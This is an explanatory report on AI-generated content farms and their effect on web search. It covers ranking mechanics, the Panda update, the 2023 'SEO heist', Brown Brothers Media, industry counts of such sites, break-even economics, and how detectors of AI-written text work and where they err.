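# AI-Generated Content Farms and Their Effect on Web Search

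## Content farms, search engines and AI answers

A content farm is a website or network of websites that publishes many low-cost pages, mainly to attract search traffic or advertising revenue. Around 2010, companies such as Demand Media, which owned the how-to site eHow, paid thousands of freelancers ten or twenty dollars an article to answer whatever people were typing into Google. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, operators have turned to language models, which can write an article for a cent or two. The sites still earn money by showing advertisements to readers who arrive from search engines.

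People disagreed about the term early on. In January 2011 Matt Cutts, who led Google's web spam team, defined content farms as "sites with shallow or low-quality content". A blogger replied in Managing Greatness' *This Week in Content Farms* (2011) that the term had first meant the systematic creation of thousands of in-demand pages a day. That definition fits eHow, but it also fits Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site that programmers rely on. Cutts defined content farms by their text and the blogger defined them by their method of production, but the better test is why a page exists.

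Much of the confusion since then comes from treating three properties of a page as one: that a language model wrote it, that it is bad, and that its publisher made it mainly to catch search traffic. Any of these can occur without the others. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) describes a classifier for AI-dominant sites, whose informational prose is mostly AI-generated. Many of the sites it flagged belong to plumbers, heating contractors and behavioural health clinics that sell real services and have appointment forms on the page. Others are hobby blogs about gemstones or bird care with no visible income. AI-generated text also appears on sites that are not content farms. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) ran a detector (software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text) on pages that AI search tools had cited. It flagged 44 of 1,078 pages on PubMed Central,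 the US archive of biomedical papers, and 61 of 520 on Reddit.

People wrote eHow's articles, and some were useful. The editor who covered Google's changes in Search Engine Land's *Panda Update* had used an eHow article to connect a router to his parents' computer, but had also found one on how to pour a glass of water.

The largest cluster that He and Govindan found is a clear example of a modern content farm. Its 18 sites collect advertising money through one Google account and together hold over 290,000 posts. Each site covers a single narrow subject, such as eggs, and credits every article to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait.

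### How a page reaches a reader

Suppose the egg site posts an article on peeling boiled eggs. Before anyone can find it through Google, a crawler, which is a program that follows links from page to page, has to download it. Google does not promise to crawl, index or show any given page. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site, reported, citing a US court ruling of September 2025, that spam scores and measures of quality and popularity affect which pages Google crawls and how often. Google can therefore crawl a site with a bad record less often or skip some of its pages.

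The article then goes into the index, the store of crawled pages that a search engine draws its results from. Google's software renders the page as a browser would, analyses its words, and works out whether it is an original or a version of another page. When several pages are nearly the same, Google's systems show only the most relevant one. Alongside this, Google runs a spam-detection system called SpamBrain, which enforces policies that include a ban on "scaled content abuse", the making of many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. Content farms have always been difficult for spam filters. Gruber (2011) described them as low-quality pages designed to appear in search results rather than spam in the classic sense, and wrote that their makers try to look as little like spammers as they can.

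Ranking means putting pages in order for a query. Because the index covers hundreds of billions of pages, software called a retriever first picks out candidates. A term-based retriever scores a page higher when it contains the words of the query, and rare words count for more than common ones. A neural retriever converts the query and the page into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how close the two lists are, so "getting the shell off a hard-cooked egg" can match the farm's article on peeling. This difference matters for farms, since He and Govindan cite earlier experiments in which neural retrievers favoured AI-generated text and term-based ones did not. Google uses both words and meanings. In *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google’s Pandu Nayak*, the Google executive described a first cut that leaves tens of thousands of pages. Further signals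 reduce these to several hundred, and machine-learned models then help to order what remains.

Links are among those signals. PageRank, which Google has used since its launch, scores a page by the number and importance of the links pointing to it. In its original form the score of a page p is

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

where the sum runs over every page q that links to p, L(q) is the number of links on q, N is the number of pages in the collection, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. Each page thus divides most of its own score among the pages it links to. One link from an important page that links to little else can outweigh hundreds from pages that nobody links to. The version in use today differs a good deal from this one, according to Google's guide to its ranking systems, but it remains part of the core.

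Few people link to a content farm because they like it, so operators look for other ways to raise its search ranking. He and Govindan found 32 near-identical AI-dominant sites that carried no advertisements. All of them linked to sites in SAPE, a Russian network whose customers pay for links to lift their rankings. Other operators take over old domains. CGS.org once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies, and later hosted generic blog posts on anything from weather to tattoos. An old domain can keep the links it received from other sites during its earlier use, which would be a good reason to take it over, though He and Govindan did not test whether this was the motive.

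Google also weighs the quality of whole sites, but its guide describes ranking as mainly a judgement about single pages. According to the court ruling, most of the quality score likewise comes from the page itself, and PageRank is one component. A farm with no reputation may therefore rank well if its pages read well enough.

If the article survives all this, it appears in the search results, where its position matters. Golebiewski and boyd (2018) reported in *Data Voids* that fewer than 3% of queries on Microsoft's search engine Bing led anyone to the second page. The first page is easiest to reach when there is little competition. Golebiewski coined the term "data void" for queries with few reliable pages, where weak ones come up by default. Their example was Harrold-Oklaunion, which they describe as a Texas town of roughly 500 people. Google and Bing both listed tens of thousands of results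 for the name, but most of the first page came from services that automatically generate a page for every town in the country. They judged that almost anyone could get a new site onto that page with a little optimisation. Removing bad pages does not fix a data void, because new bad pages replace them when there are no good ones.

Google has sometimes put a warning above low-quality results. The 2025 study *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* found these warnings on 0.021% of queries in its first round of crawling and 0.015% in its second. By the third round, Google had apparently dropped them, though many of the same queries still returned poor pages.

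Content farms can now reach readers through AI answers as well as ordinary search results. An AI answer, such as one from Google's AI Overviews or ChatGPT search, is a summary that a model writes from retrieved web pages, with links to the pages it cites as sources. Google can cite a page only if it is indexed and eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet, according to Google's *AI features and your website*. The model may also search for queries related to the user's question, a technique called query fan-out. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, Google's examples are "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Farms have always written for narrow queries like these, so a page that would never rank for the user's own words might still get into the answer through one of the extra searches.

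A high search rank does not guarantee a citation in Google's AI Overviews. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026) followed 11,751 search keywords through the autumn of 2026 and measured how often AI Overviews cited the pages in Google's top ten. The rate fell by 4.2 percentage points in the first week of September, but by November it was 3.5 points above its level before the drop. On keywords where Amazon stayed in the top ten throughout, its citation rate dropped from 60% to 25% before mostly recovering. Google had evidently changed how it chose sources.

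### Farms before language models

Demand Media used algorithms to choose what to publish. According to Shaver (2010), one algorithm took in what people were searching for, which keywords advertisers were buying and what already existed on the web. A second turned the resulting keywords into headlines, which an editor proofread and freelancers picked up as assignments. The company estimated each piece's revenue before anyone wrote it (Poynter, 2009). Its chief executive, Richard Rosenblatt, had found that assignments chosen this way earned 4.9 times as much as ideas from editors. More than 7,000 writers produced 5,000 articles and videos a day, at $10 to $20 apiece, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media posts $6.4-million loss in fourth quarter*.

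Demand Media's business depended on search. According to the company's filing for its stock market launch, examined in Search Engine Land's *Demand Media’s IPO*, about 40% of page views came directly from search engines, and Google's advertising supplied 26% of revenue in the first half of 2010. The same article found that eHow had two articles titled "How to Apply for a Credit Card Online" and a third titled "How to Apply Online for Credit Cards". A reader needs only one of these, but people word the same search in different ways.

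Operators who would not pay freelancers could use a cheaper method called article spinning, in which software rewords an existing article by swapping in synonyms or choosing at random among marked alternatives for each phrase. One article could yield dozens of versions that a check for copied text would not match. The prose was often dreadful, since a program that treats "great" and "good" as synonyms will change "Great Britain" to "Good Britain".

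On 24 February 2011 Google changed its ranking to demote such material, and named the change Panda after an engineer. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) reported that the change affected 11.8% of US queries and described the targets as sites that add little for users, copy from others or are "just not very useful". Panda also demoted 84% of the several dozen domains that users of a Google browser extension had blocked most often. Google called this strong independent confirmation, but it shows only that the change caught sites people disliked, not how many decent sites it also demoted.

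Outside measurements of Panda's effects were mixed. Sistrix, a search analytics firm, compared rankings on a million keywords, and Search Engine Land's *Number Crunchers* published the results. Associated Content, which belonged to Yahoo, lost 93% of its visibility, Suite101 94% and HubPages 87%. But eHow, widely seen as the main target, rose from 270 to 310 on Sistrix's visibility index, while Springer's archive of academic papers lost 49% of its top positions. In April, Singhal (2011), the engineer in charge of ranking, announced that Google had extended Panda to all English-language searches and begun to use data on which sites people blocked. Sistrix then measured a 66% drop for eHow.

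A fifth to a quarter is a better estimate of eHow's traffic loss than Sistrix's two thirds. Adweek's *Demand Media* covered a statement in which the company called the Sistrix figure "significantly overstated", and it was probably right. The index estimates visibility from a fixed set of keywords, which would miss most of the many rare queries that eHow relied on. The company's own figures, in Fortune (2011), were a 20% fall in visits from search engines and a 12% fall in eHow's page views. It had good reason to choose a flattering number, but data from the audience-measurement firm ComScore provide an outside check. They show visitors falling by about a quarter, from 75.5 million in January 2011 to just under 57 million in July, then recovering to 61.3 million a year after the peak. Some of the drop may be seasonal.

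Panda did not ruin Demand Media immediately. Page views across all the company's sites rose 26% over 2011, according to *Demand Media sees record revenue and page views*. But Panda led the company to halve its spending on cheap how-to articles, remove thousands of redundant ones and begin requiring subject expertise from its writers. Google incorporated Panda into its core ranking systems in 2015.

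### What language models changed

Language models made web pages much cheaper to produce. To test their classifier, He and Govindan had language models write new body text for 1,172 websites of 15 pages each on a budget of $300, or less than two cents a page. At eHow's lowest rate, the same 17,580 pages would have cost about $176,000. Hosting, domain names and any human checking cost extra, but an operator can skip the checking.

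A lower price also makes more topics worth covering. If advertising earns $5 per thousand views, a $15 article needs 3,000 views to pay for itself, and a two-cent page needs four. Queries too rare to interest Demand Media become profitable, and good pages for these queries are often scarce.

AI-dominant sites also appear to be publishing more. Among sites in Bing's results that had published steadily before ChatGPT, He and Govindan found that the median AI-dominant site had 2.3 times as many newly archived pages afterwards as before, compared with 0.7 times for other sites. The gap is wide, though Internet Archive captures are only a rough proxy for what a site publishes.

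Language models have also made copying harder to detect. A duplicate check typically cuts a text into chunks, computes a short fingerprint of each and looks for the same fingerprints elsewhere. Spinning was an attempt to evade this check, but it produced clumsy text that any reader could recognize. A language model asked for an article on peeling eggs writes fluent sentences that match no earlier page, even when the facts and structure are the same as in a hundred others. It can do so again for every variant of the query. Search engines can still look at things other than the text, such as who owns the site, how fast it grows, who links to it and whether readers come back.

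Each kind of evidence about these sites has limits. Journalists can identify an operator and trace the money, but they look for striking cases and cannot tell how typical those are. Tests of detectors measure error rates on texts of known origin, and those rates may not hold for text from newer models. Web samples, such as the one behind Visokay, Pan and colleagues' *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), can be used to estimate how common AI-generated text is, but the estimates include the detector's mistakes and count pages that nobody reads. Search audits record what a reader would see for a chosen set of queries, but not why those results rank where they do. Experiments can isolate the reason by changing one thing at a time, usually in a system much simpler than Google's. Enforcement records come largely from the companies doing the enforcing. Surveys record what people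 say about trust, which may not match how they behave when they search.

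## Investigations of the sites and their operators

Starting a content farm takes little money or skill. A reporter for 404 Media, a technology news site, hired a freelancer on the marketplace Fiverr to build one, and the experiment cost $365.63. The site, Prototype.Press, used ChatGPT to rewrite other outlets' news. In a week it published dozens of short articles in perfect English. The reporter did no work on them and noticed no errors. Larger operators take similar steps, but they choose their topics more carefully and often start with a previously used domain.

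### From a list of topics to a paying site

An operator first has to decide what to write about. Demand Media used algorithms, but it is cheaper to copy a rival's site map, the file that lists a site's pages for search engines. A successful site's page titles make a good keyword list because they show which questions people ask. The egg site and its sister sites instead each published between 8,358 and 26,316 posts on a single keyword, by He and Govindan's count.

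The operators then give the titles to a language model as prompts, and many do not seem to read the output. On RAMIndustries.com, every car-maintenance guide was published with a scrap of the formatting code that chatbots put before a block of HTML still at the top.

Each egg site has a single invented author, but other operators invent whole staffs. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, examined sports sites that belong to Clickout Media and ran three writers' portraits through Identifai, a service that detects AI-generated images. Identifai classed all three as AI-generated. Image detectors make mistakes, but the writers also had almost no presence online beyond their own byline pages. Each published several articles a day, along with pieces about betting and casinos. A very high output can also be a sign that an author is invented. 404 Media counted more than 500 articles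 in 30 days, about 17 a day, under one name on a site called WatchdogWire.

Many operators also look for old domains with a reputation. Examiner.com, for example, once belonged to a legitimate news service. 404 Media pointed out that some sites now full of AI-generated text may have got into Google News long before consumer chatbots existed, and stayed there. Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck* summarises a WIRED series in which Knibbs found one entrepreneur in Serbia running over 2,000 revived sites, including the domains of the Hong Kong newspaper Apple Daily and an official Vatican website. Google's spam policies now prohibit reviving expired domains to exploit their reputation.

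Most farms that carry advertising rely on programmatic advertising, in which software auctions each space on the page and the advertiser often does not know where the ad will run. Others earn money by selling links, as the 32 SAPE sites do, or by charging companies for sponsored articles.

### The "SEO heist" of 2023

In November 2023 Jake Ward, a marketer, announced on X that he had carried out an "SEO heist", stealing search traffic from a client's competitor. SEO, or search engine optimisation, is the business of getting pages to rank higher in search results. The client was Causal, a startup that sells business-planning software, and the competitor was Exceljet, a site of Excel tutorials that David and Lisa Bruns had built over eleven years.

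According to Business Insider's *Inside the first 'SEO heist' of the AI era* (2023), Ward and his partner downloaded Exceljet's site map, which listed about 1,800 pages, and gave the addresses to AI writing tools. The tools produced an article on each subject. According to del Principe's *I Asked Experts if an AI 'SEO Heist' is Worth It*, this took a few hours and nobody reviewed the results.

Ward saw nothing unusual in this because, he argued, cheap human writers also paraphrase the top few Google results, and "AI is smarter than 99% of the people writing those articles". The practice is old, but at eHow's lowest rate, 1,800 articles would have cost $18,000 and taken weeks to commission. One of Causal's articles described an Excel feature that does not exist, and Google chose the article as a featured snippet, the highlighted answer at the top of the results.

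Del Principe asked Aja Frost, who ran growth at the marketing company HubSpot, why Google had not caught the copies. She guessed that the articles differed enough from the originals to pass Google's duplicate checks, since the tool had used Exceljet's pages only as a template. She also thought the subject helped, because an article on joining two cells in Excel reads much the same whoever writes it, while an opinion column or original reporting would be harder to replace.

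Business Insider reported that weekly visits to Causal rose from under 10,000 in May 2022 to 200,000 around the start of 2023 and over 610,000 in early October, citing estimates from Ahrefs, a search analytics firm. These figures are almost certainly monthly totals. *The 25 Biggest Traffic Losers in SaaS in 2024* (Law, 2024) gives Ahrefs' estimate for the whole of August 2023 as 307,158. Ward claimed 3.6 million visits over about 18 months. The estimates add up to roughly 3.8 million over that time if they are monthly, but to more than 16 million if they are weekly.

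Exceljet fell from about 2 million users a month in 2022 to just over 1 million in 2023. If the estimates are monthly, Causal received around 300,000 visits a month over the first ten months of 2023. Even if all of those visits had come at Exceljet's expense, they would explain only about a third of its loss. The true share is probably smaller, because only about 1,800 of the 5,868 Causal pages appearing in search that August came from the Exceljet list. Bruns had also started a technical rebuild of his site, and Google had changed its ranking several times, which may have reduced Exceljet's traffic too.

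Causal's traffic collapsed soon after Ward's post went viral. Ahrefs's estimate of its monthly traffic fell to about 190,000 by mid-December and to 1,485 by August 2024, 99.5% lower than a year earlier. Law attributes this to a manual penalty, which Google's staff impose by hand. Google declined to comment. Patrick Stox, also of Ahrefs, could not confirm a penalty but could think of no other cause except the deletion of many pages. A penalty probably explains the first fall. The August figure also reflects Causal's decision to redirect the offending articles to its blog's home page, which would have ended their rankings anyway.

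### Brown Brothers Media

Unlike Ward, who copied another site's topics, Brown Brothers Media bought whole sites. Three Australian brothers, Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown, founded the company in 2020, registered it in Singapore and ran it from Vietnam, where living and labour were cheap. At first they published mainly their own brands, such as the blogs Hack Spirit and Ideapod. *Read This* (Gillis, 2026), a summary of the case for the AV Club, describes gig workers in Vietnam and the Philippines writing cheap articles until language models could do it. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026), an investigation for the technology site Futurism, cites former insiders who said the company fired a large proportion of its writers in 2024. A few months later, Justin Brown posted a video warning that writers should be "scared right now" about AI.

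Brown Brothers Media then bought DMNews in February 2025 and later that year took over Silicon Canals, an 11-year-old Dutch publication about technology startups. Brown Brothers Media (2025) described the Silicon Canals purchase as a "six-figure, asset-based deal" and promised that the editorial focus would continue uninterrupted. VegOut, a plant-based food magazine, and Space Daily also joined the network. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media*, found that the company bought more websites as it automated more of its writing. This makes commercial sense because names that Google and readers already trust are scarce, even when articles cost almost nothing to produce.

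Futurism's reporters counted many thousands of AI-generated articles a month across the network and found plagiarism, fabricated first-hand accounts and invented experts with fake credentials. VegOut's founder, Maggie Ortlieb, said the new owners had "turned it into just another AI-written content website". When the reporters began asking questions, the company started deleting articles in bulk.

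Brown Brothers Media had described its network quite differently in public. Its *Company News* describes a commitment across the network to accuracy, source attribution and "transparent authorship", and its page for advertisers promises human editorial oversight and a "brand-safe environment". Gillis reports that the company admitted to varying degrees of AI assistance, while Futurism concluded that much of the network was entirely AI-generated. The invented authors are harder to excuse than the AI, because a publisher can have good reasons to use a language model, while inventing an expert serves only to mislead readers.

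The company itself is the source of its best-known figure, 50 million page views a month. The figure appeared in a Brown Brothers Media press release in May 2025 and again in the Silicon Canals announcement that November. Between the two, the company seems to have bought VegOut, which supposedly reached over 100 million readers in 2025 alone. Adding a magazine of that size should have raised the reported traffic, so the company seems to have repeated the figure without updating it. If the figure is roughly right, the company had more page views than the US broadcaster NPR and nearly as many as the Washington Post, according to Gillis.

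Most of the traffic appeared to come from Google. Futurism published screenshots of Brown Brothers articles at the top of Google News' "For You" tab, which recommends stories without a search. The network ran long, emotionally manipulative headlines and published many slight variations on one story, which pushed other outlets' reporting down the page. The company told advertisers that most visitors came through ordinary search and a significant portion through Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles. The screenshots capture only particular moments, so they don't establish how often the sites reached the top of the "For You" tab or how they ranked in search.

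Google gave Futurism only a generic comment before the investigation came out on 17 September 2026. By 30 September the company that had bought the sites had stopped publishing, according to Futurism's follow-up, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026). *Σκάνδαλο στην αμερικανική δημοσιογραφία με εταιρεία που αγόραζε site* (Κοσμά, 2026), published on a Greek news site on 5 October, reported that the sites had disappeared from Google News. Searches for their exact names turned up only their social media accounts, mentions elsewhere and unrelated organisations. Deleting articles would not remove a site's home page from a search for its name, so Google had probably removed the sites. It had taken no lasting action before reporters published their findings.

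### Operators that nobody exposed

These operators became known because they were conspicuous. Ward advertised what he had done, and Brown Brothers' headlines appeared at the top of Google News. Reporters have little reason to investigate someone who earns a few hundred dollars a month from each of forty dull websites, or someone whose sites never found any readers. Case reports are therefore a poor guide to the typical operator and probably make the business look more profitable than it usually is.

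He and Govindan's study is less exposed to this problem because they started from samples of the web and of Bing's results and only then looked for owners. Their classifier rarely mistook human-written sites for AI-dominant ones in their tests. Sites that share an account on AdSense, Google's advertising service for publishers, send their revenue to the same recipient, as do sites that share an affiliate tag, a code that credits a site with commission on sales. Of 2,093 sites with either kind of identifier, 256 shared one with another site in the study. Sharing an AdSense account was about twice as common among AI-dominant sites, at 17.3% against 8.8%.

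Most sites, then, shared no identifier with another site in the sample. But the method is bound to miss many connections, because an owner can open several accounts and the researchers checked at most three pages per site. More importantly, a sample of the web will usually include only some of an owner's sites, and if it includes only one site from a network of ten, that site looks independent. The 18 egg-style sites may well be part of a larger network. Of the 85 groups with shared identifiers, 24 also contained sites that were not AI-dominant, so some owners evidently run both AI-dominant sites and others.

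Shared software is weaker evidence of common ownership. He and Govindan found 1,094 AI-dominant sites in 270 groups with identical technical components, but about half of them used a combination that also appeared on sites that were not AI-dominant. The 32 link-selling sites are a more convincing case because they all serve the same three unusual database queries, which indicates that they share source code. Without that match, each would have looked like a harmless blog about jewellery or science with no obvious income.

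The study also shows how often operators reuse old domains. Of the 2,470 AI-dominant sites in Bing's results, 1,669 had a page in the Internet Archive from before 2023. About a fifth of these older domains had hardly any archived pages and seemed to have been unused or parked (showing only a placeholder). Another 13.7% had once been active but had no archived pages from 2020 to 2022. The figures for other sites were 1.6% and 4.2%, so the Archive's patchy coverage cannot explain the difference. HackySackGame.com, for example, showed a parked page in 2013 and later gave advice on injuries.

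The other two thirds were active sites whose existing or new owners switched them to AI-generated text. Among sites with enough surviving pages to compare, a detector flagged 5.4% of pages from before ChatGPT's release and 65.3% of later pages as AI-generated. Brown Brothers is thus an extreme example of a fairly common practice, though He and Govindan could not tell how many of these sites had changed owners.

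AI-dominant sites also earn money differently. In the web sample, 79.6% had a clear financial motive, compared with 59.9% of other sites. They more often used advertising networks that accept almost anyone, such as AdSense (16.9% against 12.1%) and Ezoic (2.4% against 0.9%), and less often used networks that are selective or run more elaborate auctions (3.7% against 6.3%). Only 3.1% had subscription or donation links, against 8.6% of other sites, and they were a third as likely to use newsletter tools. He and Govindan infer that these sites make money from one-off visits.

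Five in six AI-dominant sites did not use AdSense. Advertising farms are the easiest type to describe, but they are not typical of AI-dominant sites.

### Counts from companies that sell protection

The most widely quoted count of these sites comes from NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news outlets. Its list grew from 49 sites in May 2023 to 3,006 by March 2026, in 16 languages. An AI detector from Pangram Labs first flags sites with a substantial portion of AI-generated content, then NewsGuard's analysts review them and remove false positives.

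NewsGuard's standard for including a site is not entirely clear. Its announcement of the system gave three criteria: substantial AI content, no clear disclosure of it, and a presentation that would lead an average reader to assume that people wrote the articles. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, NewsGuard's running tracker by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, lists a fourth: strong evidence that nobody exercises significant oversight, such as leftover chatbot error messages. The tracker and the announcement both give a total of 3,006. The fourth criterion would exclude many well-run sites, so it matters whether the analysts still apply it.

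Much of the recent growth in NewsGuard's count may come from better detection. The total more than doubled in the year to March 2026, an average of a little over 125 new sites a month, but the company put the current rate at 300 to 500. Farms may have multiplied faster, though automated scanning will also find sites that analysts looking for error messages would have missed, including some that had existed for years. The list is still incomplete. The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* reports that NewsGuard had earlier called the true number likely much higher.

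The sites serve different purposes. NewsGuard has linked 358 of them, about one in eight, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that imitates local newspapers. These sites exist to spread propaganda, and most would not count as content farms as this report uses the term. Others plainly depend on advertising. In October 2025 a site called News 24 falsely claimed that Coca-Cola, which is not a Super Bowl sponsor, had threatened to withdraw its sponsorship over the choice of half-time performer. The story carried advertisements from Expedia, AT&T and Google's YouTube, among others.

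DoubleVerify, which measures online advertising, counts ad requests, the messages a page sends to an auction when it has an ad space to fill. Flynn and Fischer (2026) report its figures for Axios in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*. Requests from pages of low-quality AI-generated content rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. In the second quarter, there were more than five times as many such sites as a year earlier, while their total traffic had quadrupled, so the average site was getting less traffic.

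One page view can send many ad requests, and not every request leads to a sale. If every view sent ten, Brown Brothers' claimed 50 million monthly views would produce 500 million requests, more than half of DoubleVerify's September total for all such pages. One company is unlikely to account for that much of the market. Either Brown Brothers exaggerated its traffic, DoubleVerify sees only part of the advertising on these sites, or both. The figures are more useful for showing growth than for measuring the size of the market.

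Both firms sell screening against the sites they count, which gives them a commercial reason to define the category broadly and publicise its growth. NewsGuard licenses its list to advertisers, who can use it through buying platforms such as The Trade Desk to avoid bidding on those sites, and DoubleVerify sells a similar service. NewsGuard offers its full list on request but does not publish it, so outsiders cannot easily check the entries.

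### How long a farm has to survive

An operator who pays in advance for a site needs it to keep its search traffic until advertising has covered the cost. With S for the cost of setting up the site, N for the number of articles, c for the cost of each, v for the monthly views per article and r for the advertising revenue per thousand views, the break-even time in months is

t = (S + N × c) / (N × v × r / 1000)

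A search engine that cuts off the traffic before t makes the farm lose money.

A site that cost $366 to set up, as 404 Media's did, and had 1,800 articles, as in Ward's project, at two cents each would cost $402 in total. The break-even times assume revenue of $5 per thousand views, an illustrative figure. Sites on entry-level advertising networks may well earn less, and at $1 every break-even time would be five times as long. The last column shows the same site with writers paid $15 an article, the middle of eHow's old range.

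| Monthly views per article | Monthly revenue | Break-even with a language model | Break-even with paid writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $900 | 2 weeks | 2.5 years |
| 10 | $90 | 4.5 months | 25 years |
| 1 | $9 | 3.7 years | about 250 years |

Causal averaged about 110 visits a month for each copied article, if every visit went to one of them. A farm that did as well would cover its $402 in costs in two weeks. But Causal took about eight months to reach 200,000 visits a month, and a site that grew steadily at that pace would take about two and a half months to cover its costs. Google would have to act within that time to keep the farm from breaking even. Causal's articles had been getting visitors for about 18 months before Ward drew attention to them.

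Most farms will do much worse, but an operator can run many. A site that matched Ward's 3.6 million visits would earn $18,000, enough to pay for 44 sites at $402 each. To make a hundred such attempts unprofitable, a filter would have to stop 98 of them before they earned anything. With ten views per article and the same 18 months of life, the filter would have to stop 76, but this figure depends heavily on the set-up cost. An operator who reuses one design, as the owner of the 32 link-selling sites did, might pay only about $10 for each new domain and $36 for its articles. The filter would then have to stop 98 even at ten views per article.

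Buying an established title is riskier. At $5 per thousand views, recovering $100,000, the lowest six-figure price, takes 20 million views. Brown Brothers took over Silicon Canals around the end of 2025, and the site lost its place in Google about nine months later. To recover that price, Brown Brothers needed over two million views a month from that site alone, before other expenses. A network with 50 million views might manage this. If Google had acted within three months, the site would have needed nearly seven million a month.

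Advertisers can also lengthen the break-even time, without Google's help, by refusing to bid on a site. If enough of them refuse that its revenue falls from $5 to $1 per thousand views, the farm with ten views per article needs 22 months to recover its costs instead of four and a half.

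## Tests of tools that detect AI-generated text

To stop a content farm before it covers its costs, a filter has to recognise the farm while its articles are still new. The obvious way is to check the text, and several companies and research groups have built detectors for AI-generated writing. NewsGuard's list, He and Govindan's study and *Synthetic Sources?* all rely on detectors, so detection errors affect their counts.

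### Predictability scores and trained classifiers

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text so far. The model can score an existing text by the probability it gives to each token in it, based on the tokens before. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the text's log-perplexity. AI-generated text tends to have low log-perplexity because models mostly pick tokens that other models rate as likely, while people more often choose unlikely ones.

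Perplexity alone is a misleading signal when a text's subject is unusual. *DACTYL* (2025) repeats a well-known example in which a model is asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer combines words that rarely occur together, so its perplexity is high even though a model wrote it. The detector doesn't have access to the request that explains this combination.

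Binoculars, a free detector introduced in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024), corrects for this with a second model. At each position the second model gives a probability for every possible next token, and the first model scores those predictions. The result, called cross-perplexity, estimates how much surprise to expect from a text on this subject. The Binoculars score divides the actual surprise by the expected surprise:

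B = [Σᵢ −log P₁(xᵢ)] / [Σᵢ Σᵥ −P₂(v) log P₁(v)]

Here xᵢ is the i-th token of the text, v runs over the whole vocabulary, and P₁ and P₂ are the two models' probabilities at position i, given the tokens before it. A low score suggests that a machine wrote the text. As an invented example, suppose the capybara answer has a log-perplexity of 3.4 and a human-written article on eggs has 2.8. On perplexity alone, the capybara answer looks more human. If their cross-perplexities are 4.0 and 2.8, their scores are 0.85 and 1.0, so the capybara answer correctly looks more machine-written.

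Binoculars does not need training on examples of AI-generated text, so in principle it can detect text from models created after it was built. Pangram, a commercial detector, is a neural network that Pangram Labs trained on labelled examples. According to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), the company matches human texts with AI-generated ones that closely resemble them. Otherwise, a network trained on human news reports and AI-generated recipes, for example, could score well just by telling news from recipes.

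Detectors often disagree about the same text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used GPTZero to check 500 articles that Pangram, a rival detector, had labelled AI-generated and 500 that Pangram had labelled human. GPTZero classified 108 of the first group as human and 10 of the second as AI. Nobody knew who had written the articles, so it was impossible to tell from this comparison which detector was right. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked seven detectors. Pangram came first with an overall score of 0.982 and GPTZero second with 0.909, while most of the open-source ones, including Binoculars, ranked lower. Originality.ai, a commercial detector, was good at catching AI-generated text but wrongly flagged more human writing.

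### False alarms and base rates

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts or sites it wrongly flags, and its false negative rate is the share of AI-generated ones it misses. Lowering one usually raises the other. He and Govindan cite results on RAID, a standard collection of test texts, where cutting the false positive rate of the detector Binoculars from 5% to 1% raised its false negative rate from 20% to 27%.

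A false positive rate of 1% sounds harmless, but human-written sites greatly outnumber the others. He and Govindan give the example of a web where 5% of sites are AI-dominant. Out of 10,000 sites, 500 are AI-dominant and 9,500 are not. A detector that catches all 500 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces 95 false alarms, so 95 of its 595 flags, about one in six, are mistakes. In general, if p is the share of AI-dominant sites, f the false positive rate and m the false negative rate,

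share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + (1 − m)p]

The table assumes a detector that misses nothing. With the 27% false negative rate from RAID, the detector in the example would catch 365 of the 500 sites, and about one flag in five would be wrong.

| False positive rate | 1% of sites AI-dominant | 5% AI-dominant | 20% AI-dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% of flags wrong | 2% | 0.4% |
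| 1% | 50% | 16% | 4% |
| 5% | 83% | 49% | 17% |

Even if a detector does not change, its flags become more reliable as AI-generated text spreads. They remain doubtful in parts of the web where such text is still uncommon, such as government sites.

### Judging a site by fifteen pages

DeGenTWeb, a system by He and Govindan, lowered both error rates by judging whole sites rather than single pages. It extracts each page's main text, leaving out menus and footers. It keeps only English pages of at least 200 tokens, because Binoculars is less accurate on short texts. On one dataset, the false negative rate of Binoculars rose from 4% at 256 tokens to 20% at 128. DeGenTWeb then drops pages that are not continuous prose and pages that mostly repeat text found elsewhere on the site.

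If 15 pages remain, Binoculars scores each of them. DeGenTWeb summarizes the scores as nine percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th in steps of 10, and feeds these to a support vector machine, here a simple classifier that adds them up with weights. Percentiles give more information than an average. A site written entirely by a model should have low scores throughout, while a site with a few model-written articles should have a low 10th percentile and a high 90th.

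The researchers tested the system on sites of known origin. The human-written ones were 10,000 sites that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, had saved in October 2014. For the AI-dominant ones, they used the 1,172 sites whose body text they had replaced with output from eight language models. They also used 328 sites whose human text a model had only polished, and built 84 more with Wix and B12, two commercial AI website builders.

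In 30 trials, the researchers trained the classifier on half the 2014 sites and half the replaced ones, then tested it on the rest. In nine trials out of ten, it wrongly flagged at most 0.12% of the 2014 sites and missed at most 1.5% of the replaced ones. The false negative rates were 2.2% on the Wix sites and 2.6% on the B12 sites, but these groups were so small that each rate represents one missed site. The classifier flagged one to three of the 328 polished sites, so it rarely mistook AI-edited text for AI-generated text.

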